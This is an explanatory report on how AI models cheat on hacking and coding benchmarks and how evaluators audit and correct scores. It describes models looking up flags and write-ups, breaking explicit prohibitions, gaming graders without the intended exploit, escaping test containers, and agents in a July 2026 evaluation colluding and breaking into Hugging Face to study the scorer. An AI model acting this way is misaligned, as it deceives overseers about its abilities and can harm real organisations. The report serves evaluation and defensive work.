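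Opus 4.8 had the fewest clean passes of the four models in the baseline (35%) and the most under the standard prohibition, where it solved 20 of 23 challenges (87%). The baseline score therefore greatly understated its ability. Under the severe prohibition it solved only 14, perhaps because the threat of automatic failure also discouraged legitimate actions, although the experiment didn't test this.

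Single runs are a weak basis for ranking models. The researchers estimate that chance can make two runs of the same model differ by about four challenges out of 23. Most of the differences among these four models under the severe prohibition are within that margin, but the rise in Opus 4.8's clean passes from 8 to 20 is far outside it.

Prohibitions also changed how models cheated. Attempts involving the web fell from 161 to 76 to 25, while attempts involving the test's own files and software went from 15 to 29 to 20. Seven models that had never probed the test software in the baseline did so under the severe prohibition. The researchers suspect that the prompt redirected some of the cheating instead of stopping it, and conclude that prompts can't replace technical barriers. The full paper attributes small increases in a model's cheating to chance, which is the safer reading of single runs,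 although a shorter post on *Every Model Cheats* claims that the severe prohibition made four models cheat more.

Eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the severe prohibition. In seven transcripts, a model referred to the prohibition and then broke it. For example, after failing for a long time to solve a cryptography challenge, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a write-up and wrote that it shouldn't read it. About 80 messages later, after more failures, it opened the write-up and used values from it to get the flag.

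### Why the audits disagree

The percentages have different denominators, and they count different things.

| Audit | What it counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Challenges solved with an answer from the internet | All transcripts | 0.3% |
| Milner and colleagues | Flags looked up in an outside source | 1,056 recovered flags, from Cybench and three other benchmarks | 0.8% |
| Meerkat | Successes that involved public write-ups or overwritten tests | 464 successful transcripts | 3.4% |
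| *Every Model Cheats*, baseline | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 passes | 37.1% |
| *Every Model Cheats*, baseline | The same 78 passes | All 506 attempts | 15.4% |
| *Every Model Cheats*, baseline | All attempts to cheat, whether or not the model passed | All 506 attempts | 33.0% |

CAISI divided by all its transcripts, including those in which the model failed. If Dreadnode had done the same, its rate would have been 15.4% instead of 37.1%. The different denominators account for a factor of about two and a half in the gap between the two rates, and a factor of about fifty remains.

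The two audits also treated failed attempts differently. CAISI reports only successful cheating, whereas Dreadnode's 33.0% includes 89 attempts in which a model tried to cheat but didn't pass. The researchers mention this as one reason for the gap. It helps explain why 33.0% is higher than 15.4%, but it doesn't affect the 37.1%, which covers only passes.

The definition of a search matters more for that figure. The Meerkat study looked for confirmed use of a write-up, while Dreadnode counted the search itself. The 78 passes therefore include any in which the search found nothing, and the published totals don't separate these from passes in which the model used what it found. The share of passes that depended on a lookup is probably below 37.1%, but how far below is unclear.

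The tools are probably a large part of the explanation. Dreadnode's models had a search engine, whereas GPT-5 and o3 reached the internet through the command line and Python in CAISI's tests. The most direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, whose harness nearly doubled its success rate when they added a search tool. They also prompted the model to begin each challenge with a search, so their result combines the effects of the tool and the prompt.

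As another explanation, Dreadnode's researchers propose that other evaluators' standard prompts may already have discouraged cheating. This doesn't fit CAISI, which acknowledges in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its Cybench prompts hadn't told models not to look up flags or walkthroughs. CAISI has since added rules to several of its prompts.

CAISI also tested older models, many of which may have been less able to find a solution online, and it used all 40 Cybench challenges, not a selection of 23. Its detection method may also have missed cases. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how several language models read each transcript and rated their confidence that it contained cheating. CAISI reported the cases whose ratings averaged at least 5 out of 10, so a lookup that only one model noticed could fall below the threshold.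 Dreadnode added an automatic search for suspicious phrases after finding that its own AI reviewer overlooked cheating in long transcripts.

Nobody appears to have varied all these conditions one at a time, so it isn't possible to tell how much each one contributes to the gap. For the same reason, a reader can't subtract a percentage found in one audit from a score that another evaluator obtained with different tools and prompts.

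### When looking things up is part of the skill

A serious objection to treating every search as a flaw is that human hackers constantly look things up. Lee and colleagues regard searching as an ordinary part of solving a challenge, and point out that CTF contestants usually begin by looking up the type of weakness, known techniques and similar cases. A model tested without internet access may look less capable than it would be in an attacker's hands.

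*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a study of tests in which models operate software, makes a related distinction between tests on the live web, where looking things up is part of the ability being tested, and tests on a closed site hosted by the evaluator, who can reasonably block outside sources.

The objection also applies to the word "cheating" in Dreadnode's baseline. The prompt didn't prohibit looking up solutions, and the harness supplied a search engine, so little in the setup indicated that searching for them was wrong. But a score is meant to predict how a model would do elsewhere, and a copied answer doesn't help with that, whether or not the model broke a rule.

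CAISI's definition suggests that a lookup is acceptable if an attacker facing a comparable real system could find the same information. An attacker targeting a company's network would not find a write-up of the solution unless somebody had already broken into a similar system and published the method.

| What the model looks up | Would a real attacker have it? | What a pass still shows |
|---|---|---|
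| Manuals, software tools, general techniques | Yes | The intended skill |
| A description of a known vulnerability | Yes, once somebody has published it | The ability to exploit a known flaw, but not to discover one |
| Working attack code for that vulnerability | Sometimes | The ability to find, adapt and run other people's code |
| A write-up of the same challenge | Not for a flaw that nobody has written about | The ability to follow instructions |
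| The flag | No | The ability to search |

Whether a lookup invalidates an item therefore depends on what the test is meant to measure. A regulator who wants to know whether a model helps unskilled criminals attack out-of-date systems should let it search for published attack code, because the criminals would. The same search would invalidate a test of whether the model can write the attack itself. CAISI takes this second view in its version of CVE-Bench, where new rules let a model download the target software's source code, as human researchers often do, but forbid it to look for attack code or detailed analyses of the vulnerability.

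Some cases fall between solving a challenge and copying its answer. On a web challenge in Dreadnode's baseline, Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter. It then searched for the challenge, learned from a write-up how to bypass the filter, and carried out the attack. Unlike a model that copies a flag, it did break into the target. But it had failed to find the decisive step without help, so the pass is evidence that it can apply a published method, not that it can discover one.

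Qwen 3.6 Plus's breach of the severe prohibition is closer to legitimate research than it first appears. The values it took from the write-up came from published work by two cryptographers, Aumasson and Bernstein. If the model had recognised the type of problem and found that work itself, it would have been doing the kind of research a human expert does, but somebody else had already connected the problem to that work in the write-up.

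CAISI mentions a similar source, FactorDB, a public database of the factors of numbers. Some cryptography challenges require finding such factors, and CAISI counts looking them up as legitimate use of the internet. This is legitimate for an ordinary number, but if the factors are in the database only because an earlier contestant put them there, the model is looking up an answer to the challenge.

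Open internet access also puts people and organisations outside the test at risk. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used to allow it in its cyber tests because capable human attackers have it. In July 2026, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, models went outside the limits of the test in 10 of 122 runs and targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI will now require its evaluators to justify internet access each time, and is building finer controls that should preserve some realism.

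CAISI runs its coding tests offline, and in its cyber tests it lets models install software packages and visit only sites on an approved list. These limits stop most lookups of published solutions while leaving the model its tools and some documentation. They may also block pages that a human attacker would legitimately have used, so scores can be slightly too low.

### Checking the network, the files and the items

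To assess a score, a reader first needs to know whether the container could connect to the internet and, if so, to which sites. A statement that the model had no search tool is not enough to tell, because GPT-5 and o3 did not need one to get online. Whether the model could install packages is a separate question. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, the model got its flag from a package, and CAISI caught o3 installing a newer version of a program to read the fix it was supposed to write.

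Evaluators don't always report network settings. CAISI was running the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with internet access, and had to learn from others' published transcripts that they ran it without, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify either. If a report doesn't give the network settings, it is safer to assume that the model could look things up.

Before the test, the evaluator can search every file the model can open for the flag, solution scripts, old versions of the code, and the test software's settings. The model also shouldn't be able to reach the software that runs the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists probing that software for the solution and searching the internet among the common forms of cheating.

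One run in which a model finds no leaked answers doesn't show that the environment has none. In the study by Milner and colleagues, only five challenges exposed their flags to all six models. In others, some models found an exposed flag while the rest used a real attack or failed. A newer model may find a leftover file that every earlier one missed, so the evaluator has to repeat the search when the environment changes and watch for new shortcuts when the model changes.

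The last check is how public the items are. Searching for a challenge's name and its competition takes a few minutes and shows whether a write-up is available. Age is a rough guide, since older items have had more time to be copied online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI research tool with web access on six sets of medical questions. The tool came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many websites have copied, but to only three of the 149 questions in a newer set.

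Wang and colleagues estimate that such leaks raised scores by at most 4%, far less than the gap between pass and solve rates in Dreadnode's baseline. One likely reason is that the tool could answer many of the questions without searching, as it scored 72% on MedMCQA with web search switched off. Looking up answers inflates a score most when the answers are easy to find and the model couldn't have produced them on its own.

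Replacing the flags in public challenges would have defeated most of the lookups that Lee and colleagues logged, but it does not stop a model from following a published write-up or a memorised solution. Preventing the use of write-ups requires a restricted network or unpublished items. If the network was open and the solutions were public, the reader needs to know in how many passes the model looked for the answer.

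## Checking whether the scoring program can be satisfied without the attack

An evaluator can cut off the internet, remove every leaked file and use only unpublished items, and still credit a model with an attack it never carried out. The evaluator wants to know whether the model exploited a weakness, but the grading program can check only something observable, such as a string, a new file or a server that has stopped responding. CAISI describes the same gap in coding tests, where the evaluator wants the model to repair a fault but the grader checks whether the code passes certain tests.

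A grader can give credit for work the model didn't do, and it can refuse credit for work the model did. How far these errors shift a score depends on how good the model is. Suppose the model truly succeeds on a share *s* of the tasks, and the grader passes a share *f* of its failures and rejects a share *r* of its successes. Then:

pass rate = *s*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *s*)*f*

If *f* and *r* are both 10%, a weak model that succeeds on 10% of the tasks scores 18%, and a strong model that succeeds on 90% scores 82%. The measured gap between them is 64 points, though the true gap is 80. A model that succeeds on half the tasks scores exactly 50%, even though the grader grades one task in ten incorrectly.

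The formula uses the same *f* for every model, which is probably too simple for hacking tests. A model that is better at finding weaknesses in a website may also be better at finding them in a grader, in which case the errors would inflate strong models' scores too.

### How models passed CVE-Bench without the vulnerability

CVE-Bench accepts any of eight outcomes as a success because a model may find a different attack from the one the developers reproduced. This makes the benchmark less likely to refuse credit for a real attack, but a model may be able to produce some of these outcomes without exploiting the vulnerability.

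CAISI found that in its own 15-task version of the benchmark, at least five models (Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o) had caused the required effect on the server without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In CAISI's published example, GPT-4o was supposed to send a specially formed request that would put the server into an endless loop, but it sent random data until the server stopped responding. More than one model found the shortcuts in certain tasks, and GPT-4o was already an old model by then, so finding them didn't take unusual ability.

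A model that floods a server may not have broken any rule. In the original benchmark, Zhu and colleagues tell the model that making the website unresponsive is one of its goals. They forbid attacking the grader or anything else besides the website, and guessing passwords by brute force. Flooding the website follows these instructions. But many unprotected servers will fail under enough traffic whether or not they contain the vulnerability, so passing this way doesn't show that the model can exploit it. The same pass would be fair in a test of whether a model can take an unprotected website offline.

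CAISI says successful cheating is relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and failed attempts are much more common. On CVE-Bench, for example, some models edited the copy of the target's source code they were given to study. CAISI presumes they were trying to weaken the live target, which ran from a separate copy.

### The corrected versions

CVE-Bench's developers had already released a new version when CAISI published these cases in November 2025. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two main corrections in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

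One of the eight goals is to make the website send a request to a forbidden server. The original grader checked only that the forbidden server had received a request, so models could pass by contacting that server themselves. The developers noticed the fault because an agent running on GPT-4o, which they considered a fairly weak reasoner, kept passing a complex task. The forbidden server now accepts requests only from the website.

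The other correction concerns an attack in which the attacker puts a delay command into a database query and infers information from how long the reply takes. The original grader only looked for the command in the database's log, so a model could pass with a query in which the command never ran. The new version requires the model to extract data from a particular column.

The developers also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success and one in which anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. They list no change aimed specifically at flooding. Version 2.1 later replaced one goal, uploading an arbitrary file, with remote code execution (running commands on the target from outside).

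After a benchmark is corrected, scores already published remain uncorrected, and some new scores still come from the old version. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI still used version 1.0 for the 90% it reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, apparently on 34 of the 40 tasks.

The known faults can explain only part of that score. The four corrections affect three, nine, two and one tasks, or at most 15 in total. A score of 90% on 34 tasks is about 31 passes. Even if 15 of those were undeserved, 16 would remain, or 47% of the tasks. The true figure could be lower, because this calculation leaves out flooding and any undiscovered faults. It still suggests that much of the rise from 12.5% in early 2025 didn't come from the faults the developers corrected, although the six missing tasks make the comparison inexact.

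### What the 33% measures

The corrections grew out of a set of checks that Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They compiled it from their own experience, from 17 widely used benchmarks and from earlier reports of flaws. It rests on two conditions:

- Task validity: a model can complete the task if and only if it has the ability that the test is meant to measure. A forbidden server that the model can contact directly violates this condition.
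- Outcome validity: the grader reports a success if and only if the model has completed the task. A grader that accepts a command the database never ran violates this one.

The paper's abstract states that the checklist "reduces the performance overestimation by 33%" on CVE-Bench. The body of the paper shows that this figure is a fall of 32.5 percentage points, rounded up, rather than a third of the inflation in scores. It comes from correcting a single grading rule, the one about delay commands. The developers' later post describes the fall as "up to" 32.5%, so the figure is the largest fall that followed that correction and doesn't describe the average model or the benchmark as a whole.

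Even on that reading, the figure is hard to reconcile with the size of the benchmark. The rule applied to nine of the 40 tasks, which can contribute at most 22.5 points to an average over all 40. The correction to the forbidden server has the same problem, since it affected three tasks, worth 7.5 points, yet success rates reportedly fell by up to 10%. The 32.5 points also can't have come off the scores in the original CVE-Bench paper, where the best agent reached only 13%. Perhaps the researchers used a different agent and a smaller set of tasks. Without knowing which scores the drop was measured from, there is no basis for subtracting 33 points from a published CVE-Bench score. A model has to be rerun on the corrected version to find out what it would score with the better grader.

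Several people built both CVE-Bench and the checklist. They deserve credit for publishing the faults in their own test, but they also had an interest in showing that their checklist works. According to the paper, cybersecurity experts confirmed the improvement.

Flaws were also common in other benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten besides CVE-Bench, including Cybench, and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. All ten fell short on reporting, and eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design or implementation.

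One of the ten, τ-bench, tests whether a model can handle customer requests, such as changing a flight. A program that did nothing scored 38% on its airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. In the tasks the do-nothing program passed, the customer asks for something the airline's rules forbid, and the grader counts an unchanged database as a success.

The equivalent check for an offensive cyber benchmark is to run the grader on targets that nobody has attacked. This takes little effort, and any score above zero reveals a fault. It would have caught a task that passes by default, but not the loopholes in CVE-Bench, because a model has to take some action to exploit them.

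### When a real attack gets no credit

Graders also reject good work. OSWorld tests whether models can operate a desktop computer, and some of its tasks depend on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered the score of the model they examined by 28 points.

Bulanek (2026), in *The CVE-Bench Grader Gap*, reports a similar error in CVE-Bench. Bulanek founded Penetrify, a company that sells automated penetration testing. While evaluating an agent, he noticed runs that the benchmark had recorded as failures even though the agent reported critical weaknesses in the target. He found that in some of them the grader had crashed before reaching a verdict, and the harness had recorded the crash as a failed attack.

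He traced the crashes to conditions that a successful attack can leave behind, such as a dead process or a program that no longer responds. He also reproduced a crash without any model, by first running the benchmark's own reference attack on a clean target, where the grader accepted it. He then left a dead process on the target and ran the grader again. It crashed, and the harness would have scored the same attack as a failure.

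Bulanek concludes that the benchmark underrates the most capable agents because they disturb the target most. The mechanism is plausible, and anyone can test it because the code is public. But he doesn't estimate how much it changes scores, and nobody appears to have confirmed the fault independently. Bulanek concedes that an agent's own report of a critical weakness doesn't prove it achieved one of the eight outcomes, and says that in other runs the grader worked and correctly refused credit. The agent was probably his company's, which would give him a commercial interest.

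One of the faults Bulanek describes is in the check for remote code execution, a goal added in version 2.1, so he was evidently testing a corrected version. A benchmark may therefore still fail successful attacks after it has become stricter about undeserved passes. Bulanek has sent the developers a proposed fix.

Errors in the items can distort scores as much as errors in the grader. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark, were broken. That is roughly 220 tasks, far more than the gap between the leading models on most tests. EVMbench, a security benchmark, has the same problem on a smaller scale, since some of its vulnerabilities are disputed.

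OpenAI's earlier audit of SWE-bench Verified found faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, but *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the audit as having found tests that incorrect solutions could pass. A reader who relied on that summary would think these faults raised scores, when they lowered them.

### Ten benchmarks passed without doing the work

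In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that a program could score points on eight agent benchmarks without doing any of the tasks. In May, Wang and colleagues, also at Berkeley, tested how high such scores could go on ten benchmarks. They used BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark.

BenchJack first maps how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, and notes every point at which the grader handles something that the model controls. It then searches the code for eight kinds of flaw. Finally, it writes a program meant to get the highest score without solving any tasks, runs it and improves it. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and use only the information and actions that a model would have during a real test.

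None of the ten benchmarks tests offensive hacking. The last column of this table matches the eight kinds of flaw to cases from cyber tests by inference.

| Kind of flaw | What goes wrong | A related case in a cyber test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The model can change the environment in which the grader works | CVE-Bench's grader runs in the same container as the website under attack |
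| Answers shipped with the test | The model can reach the reference solution | A Cybench configuration file contained the flag |
| Remote code execution in the grader | The grader runs material that the model controls | One CVE-Bench check loads files that an attacker may have changed, according to Bulanek |
| Instructions to an AI judge | The model's answer includes text that persuades a language model to pass it | Less relevant, since most cyber graders are ordinary programs |
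| Weak string matching | An answer passes because it contains the right words | CVE-Bench looked for a delay command in a log |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks an easier condition than the one intended | CVE-Bench counted a failed login as a success in two tasks |
| Trust in untrusted output | The grader relies on a signal that the model can produce itself | CVE-Bench didn't check who had contacted the forbidden server |
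| Excessive permissions | The model has more access than the task requires | Some evaluators leave the internet open |

BenchJack obtained near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. It scored below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, because the tasks there differ too much for one trick to work on all of them.

BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, but this count is less informative than the scores. Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark, and some can't be exploited by themselves. One flaw that affects every task is enough to make a score meaningless, while dozens of flaws in single tasks may hardly change it. The most damaging flaws usually came from two design decisions: running the model and the grader in the same environment, and trusting results that the model could have altered.

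The experiment doesn't show that any model on a public ranking got its score this way. Wang and colleagues told a coding agent to look for flaws and gave it a list of the kinds to look for, while a model in an ordinary test gets a task and no such instruction. In Dreadnode's experiment on a different benchmark, Cybench, models with no instruction about cheating probed the test's own files or software in only 15 of 506 attempts, or 3%. A test that a determined attacker can defeat completely may still give roughly correct scores to models that don't try.

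Some models use such flaws without being told to. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developer claimed it scored 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' records of later changes. Its score would be about 61% without those answers, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying.

### Whether repairs hold

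Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. After one round of repairs, almost all of BenchJack's original programs failed. But when the researchers let BenchJack attack the repaired versions, it found new exploits, and its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, all of which had already isolated the model well from the grader. Several of the others, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, remained highly exploitable. The researchers attribute this to riskier designs that small code changes can't fix.

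On the four better-designed benchmarks, three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of tasks that BenchJack could pass by cheating to under 10%, and on OSWorld and WebArena to zero. Flaws may remain even where the share is zero, because the attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code and could have overlooked the same ones. A newer model might find some that both missed. A claim that developers have "patched" a benchmark is therefore worth little to a buyer or regulator unless somebody attacked the benchmark again afterwards.

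The paper also contains a checklist of 30 questions for benchmark developers. One item warns against silently leaving crashed tasks out of the total, which can raise the score. Bulanek complains of the opposite practice of silently counting crashes as failures, which lowers the score. Evaluators can avoid both problems by repeating any run in which the grader crashed and reporting how many runs still ended without a verdict.

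### The benchmark as a target

Cheating is harder to distinguish from competence in a hacking test than in a coding test, where a model that games the test is not doing the programming being tested. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* that cheating and competence in this field are "expressions of the same underlying capability". Evaluators ask a model to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system, and the test is itself a computer system with weaknesses.

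In a fictional test called BrokenBench, a model has to find flaws in programs that run inside containers, while the answers are stored on the host computer. The model's container gives it access to the software that manages all the containers. The model uses that access to read the answers and gets a perfect score without examining any of the programs.

They conclude from this that the test environment has to be more secure than the target. If the target is a well-examined cryptographic library and the test runs on an ordinary Linux computer, breaking out of the container may be easier than finding a flaw in the library. The requirement becomes harder to meet as tests improve. Cybench's puzzles are easier to break than a decent container, but few evaluators can build a harness more secure than the real phones and databases in FrontierCyber.

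Abdelnabi and colleagues distinguish inner protections, which are the limits that training and instructions put on a model's behaviour, from outer protections, which are technical barriers such as hardware-enforced isolation and separate storage for the answers. Nearly all of the hands-on tests use containers, so the paper's claim that current benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections is too sweeping, but it is a fair criticism of some designs. In CVE-Bench, a model that takes control of the website may also gain control of the container in which the grader runs, and the main safeguard against it altering the verdict is a rule in the prompt. Models in Dreadnode's experiment sometimes broke such rules.

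The evidence that models can score well on benchmarks without solving the tasks comes from audits of coding and other general tests. Nobody appears to have published a similar audit of the main offensive cyber benchmarks. These may be harder to game because security specialists wrote them, or easier because the models being tested have more hacking tools.

One of two ways Abdelnabi and colleagues propose to detect whether a model has bypassed a test is to hide random values in places that an honest solver has no reason to visit. If a model reproduces one of these values, it has been somewhere it shouldn't, and nobody should trust its score. This method catches a model only if it visits a place where the evaluator hid a value and that value appears in its output.

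Evaluators can also instruct an agent to cheat on their own test with a set budget, for example $10,000, and treat the environment as effectively secure if the agent fails within that budget. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a guarantee. The result also goes out of date, since a later model may break the same environment for less money, so the attacking agent should be at least as capable as the models being ranked.

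A hacking model can also pass a grader's check by accident. In another BrokenBench example, the model writes a testing tool with a bug. The tool crashes, the model attributes the crash to the program it is examining, and the grader, which checks only for a crash, records a discovery. CyberGym's grader would not record one, because it runs the model's input on the target program itself.

### The Hugging Face incident

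In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. They went outside the test on a much larger scale than in the BrokenBench example. METR investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that their main aim seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

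An agent that learns what the scoring program checks can produce exactly that and skip the rest of the task. Replacing the flags or using unpublished tasks doesn't prevent this, because those measures only protect against looking up the answers. If an agent has studied the scoring program, a pass can't count as evidence of the intended skill until somebody has established how the agent got it.

Evaluators repeat a test because independent attempts average out luck. Agents that message each other about what they have found are not making independent attempts, and one agent's discovery can turn hundreds of failures into passes. A success rate from 1,200 such runs could therefore be much less certain than one from 1,200 independent runs.

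According to OpenAI, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. For at least a week, OpenAI had no reason to distrust the evaluation's results, although the agents had left the test. The break-in was also stronger evidence of offensive ability than most benchmark tasks can provide, since the target was a real company, but a pass rate would not show it.

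Evaluators can measure this tendency directly by setting up decoys, as OpenAI did on ExploitGym. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in more than half of the tests, and a model that does this needs much stronger outer protections before its score on any hacking test can be trusted. GPT-6 Astra's clean result is more reassuring, but it covers only the decoys that OpenAI thought to set up.

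## Auditing the transcripts and correcting the score

Even if evaluators restrict the network, clean up the files and repair the grader, a model may still find a shortcut that nobody foresaw. Someone therefore has to review the transcripts, decide which passes came from the intended work and recalculate the score. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that even a well-designed benchmark needs such an audit, because models have already exploited scoring faults in ways the designers didn't expect. They concede that the methods are imperfect. An audit can miss a shortcut or reject an honest pass, so its result also needs a margin of error.

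### The steps of an audit

The procedure below combines the practices of several evaluators.

1. Fix the rules before the runs. The prompt should state what the model may not do, and the auditors need a written definition of cheating. In its new CVE-Bench prompt, CAISI tells the model that it will fail if it causes the required effect without exploiting the specified vulnerability. Clearer prompts also led CAISI's reviewing models to raise fewer false alarms.
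2. Keep full transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues point out that nobody can identify a shortcut without the complete instructions the model received. The record should also contain every command and its output, the final answer, and the grader's input and decision.
3. Screen every transcript with a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript and labels it. CAISI uses three. Each receives examples of what does and doesn't count, the official result and the intended solution, and has to cite the messages that support its verdict.
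4. Search the transcripts for telltale patterns, such as a competition's name in a web search. A simple program checks the whole of a long transcript equally well, whereas model judges tend to overlook things in the middle.
5. Reconcile the two. If the judge and the pattern search disagree, the judge looks at the disputed action again in context.
6. Send the remaining disputes to people. CAISI had people check every case of successful cheating it reported.
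7. Measure the audit's own errors. People label a sample of transcripts, including some that the audit did not flag, and the evaluator compares their labels with the audit's.
8. Publish both the pass rate and the solve rate, together with the rules and the audit's error rates.

The rules also have to specify how a flag affects the score. *UserSWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats a flag as a reason to look more closely and rejects a score only if the flagged behaviour changed the verdict, so a model that tried a shortcut and was blocked can keep its pass. Dreadnode's stricter rule excluded any pass in which the model searched for the solution, even if it found nothing. Both rules are defensible, but they produce different solve rates from the same transcripts.

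CAISI deliberately began with judges that reported too many cases, because people can discard false alarms but can't review a case that was never reported. Giving the judges the intended solutions helped especially on CTF challenges, where organisers hide flags in many ways and judges without the solution often misclassified a legitimate find as a shortcut. CAISI therefore asks benchmark developers to supply solutions in a standard format, perhaps only on request to keep them out of training data.

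Staff at AISI, CAISI, METR and other organisations give more detailed advice on the human checks in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). They recommend that the people who label transcripts see neither the program's verdict nor the result the researchers hope for. They also warn that such programs sometimes start doing the task instead of grading it, or report something that isn't in the transcript.

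In their own example, which concerns models that refuse to attempt a CTF challenge, a keyword search missed many refusals because the models phrased them differently. A model judge then matched human labels almost perfectly on 400 samples, with an F1 score of 0.998. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one number, with a maximum of 1.) But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and a judge that detects them well may still miss a leaked file among hundreds of ordinary commands. The researchers also revised their definition of a refusal after studying the judge's mistakes and checked it again on the same labels, so fresh transcripts would be needed to measure how well the revised judge works.

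An audit of the passes alone can only lower a score, so auditors should read some failures too. Kirgis and colleagues found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test, had reduced how often leading models succeeded in all five attempts by nearly 50%. They also cite a scoring bug that led METR to understate one model's result by 16%.

None of this need take much work. The *UserSWE* team updates its 13-item checklist by reading transcripts after each batch of tests, which takes about one person-day. Publishing the transcripts lets outsiders share the work. SWE-bench's maintainers had posted theirs, so other people could check which leaderboard results had benefited from a leak in the projects' version histories. An evaluator with a private test can publish a representative subset of its transcripts.

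### What CTF-ABACUS found

Milner and colleagues used a program they call CTF-ABACUS to trace the 1,056 flags in their study, which came from 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges. They tested three American models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three Chinese models (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2).

In the harness used, one copy of the model plans the attack and assigns tasks to other copies. CTF-ABACUS first arranges all the copies' actions in a single sequence, each paired with its output. A model judge labels every action with a technique and a stage of a standard penetration test, such as gathering information or exploiting a weakness. The program then looks for the first appearance of the flag, its submission, and the first action that actually exploited the target. The transcript records the first two, but the judge has to infer the third.

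The verdict depends on the order of these events. If the flag appeared in the target's output after an exploit, the program counts it as supported. If it appeared there with no exploit beforehand, the program records an "undemonstrated exploit". A flag from an outside source counts as looked up, and one that appeared first in the model's own reasoning goes to human reviewers.

Two judges from different developers, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every attempt, which guards against a judge favouring models from its own family. The main figures come from the Claude judge, though the two judges' overall results were similar.

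The transcripts supported 62% to 87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Cybench had both the lowest share of supported flags and the lowest rate of recovered flags, so a benchmark can be hard and still have many passes that don't demonstrate an attack.

When Milner and colleagues counted only flags with an observed attack behind them, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. The paper doesn't say so, but these must be percentage points. Across all models, 286 of the 1,056 flags (27%) lacked an observed attack, and that share couldn't exceed 22.6% if the figures were percentages of each model's flags.

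The new scores also changed the ranking. The rank correlation between the raw and corrected scores was 0.60, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. By the usual formula, one of the six models dropping three places while two others swap would be enough to produce that figure. All six lost similar amounts, so only models within about five points of each other can have changed places. On individual benchmarks, the correlation ranged from 0.88 on Cybench to −0.06 on the challenges from Hack The Box, a security training company.

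The size of the correction depended much more on the benchmark than on the model. It averaged 11.4 points on a small benchmark called CTFTiny and 29.8 on InterCode-CTF. A reader therefore can't apply one benchmark's correction to another.

Milner and colleagues also tested whether a simpler audit would work. Their detector found the command that first revealed the flag and classified it by keywords. It marked 28.2% of the supported flags and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. For instance, a command that lists the readable text in a program can be part of a proper analysis or can simply expose a flag that somebody left there. An auditor has to read the steps before and after the command to tell which. Pattern searches are still useful for finding passages to examine, but they can't replace that reading.

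### A shortcut or a gap in the evidence

A transcript with no attack in it doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut. The clearest evidence is the 127 flags that appeared first in a model's reasoning. Human reviewers concluded that the models had legitimately derived 115 of them, for example by working out by hand what a piece of code would output. They classed nine as recalled from training, one as leaked, one as guessed and one as unclear.

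The strict scores give no credit for the 115 derived flags, because the models never ran an attack to get them. On one reverse-engineering challenge, all six models worked out the flag by reasoning and scored zero under the strict rule. If the derived flags count, the average fall in the scores is about 12 points instead of about 20. The smaller figure is the better measure of how many passes were undeserved.

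The 151 flags that the target or its files exposed are harder to interpret. Finding a flag in plain text may be the intended solution to a beginners' puzzle, but on a harder puzzle it usually means the organisers or the evaluator left the flag exposed by mistake. The transcript doesn't show in either case whether the model could have carried out an attack.

The judge also makes mistakes in both directions. In the human re-check, reviewers disagreed with 6.5% of the supported labels and 13.3% of the exposed ones. If these rates held for all the flags, and every mistaken label belonged in the other group, about 50 flags would move from supported to exposed and about 20 would move from exposed to supported. The supported share would then be 70% instead of 73%. The re-checked sample was small, but errors of this size wouldn't change the main result.

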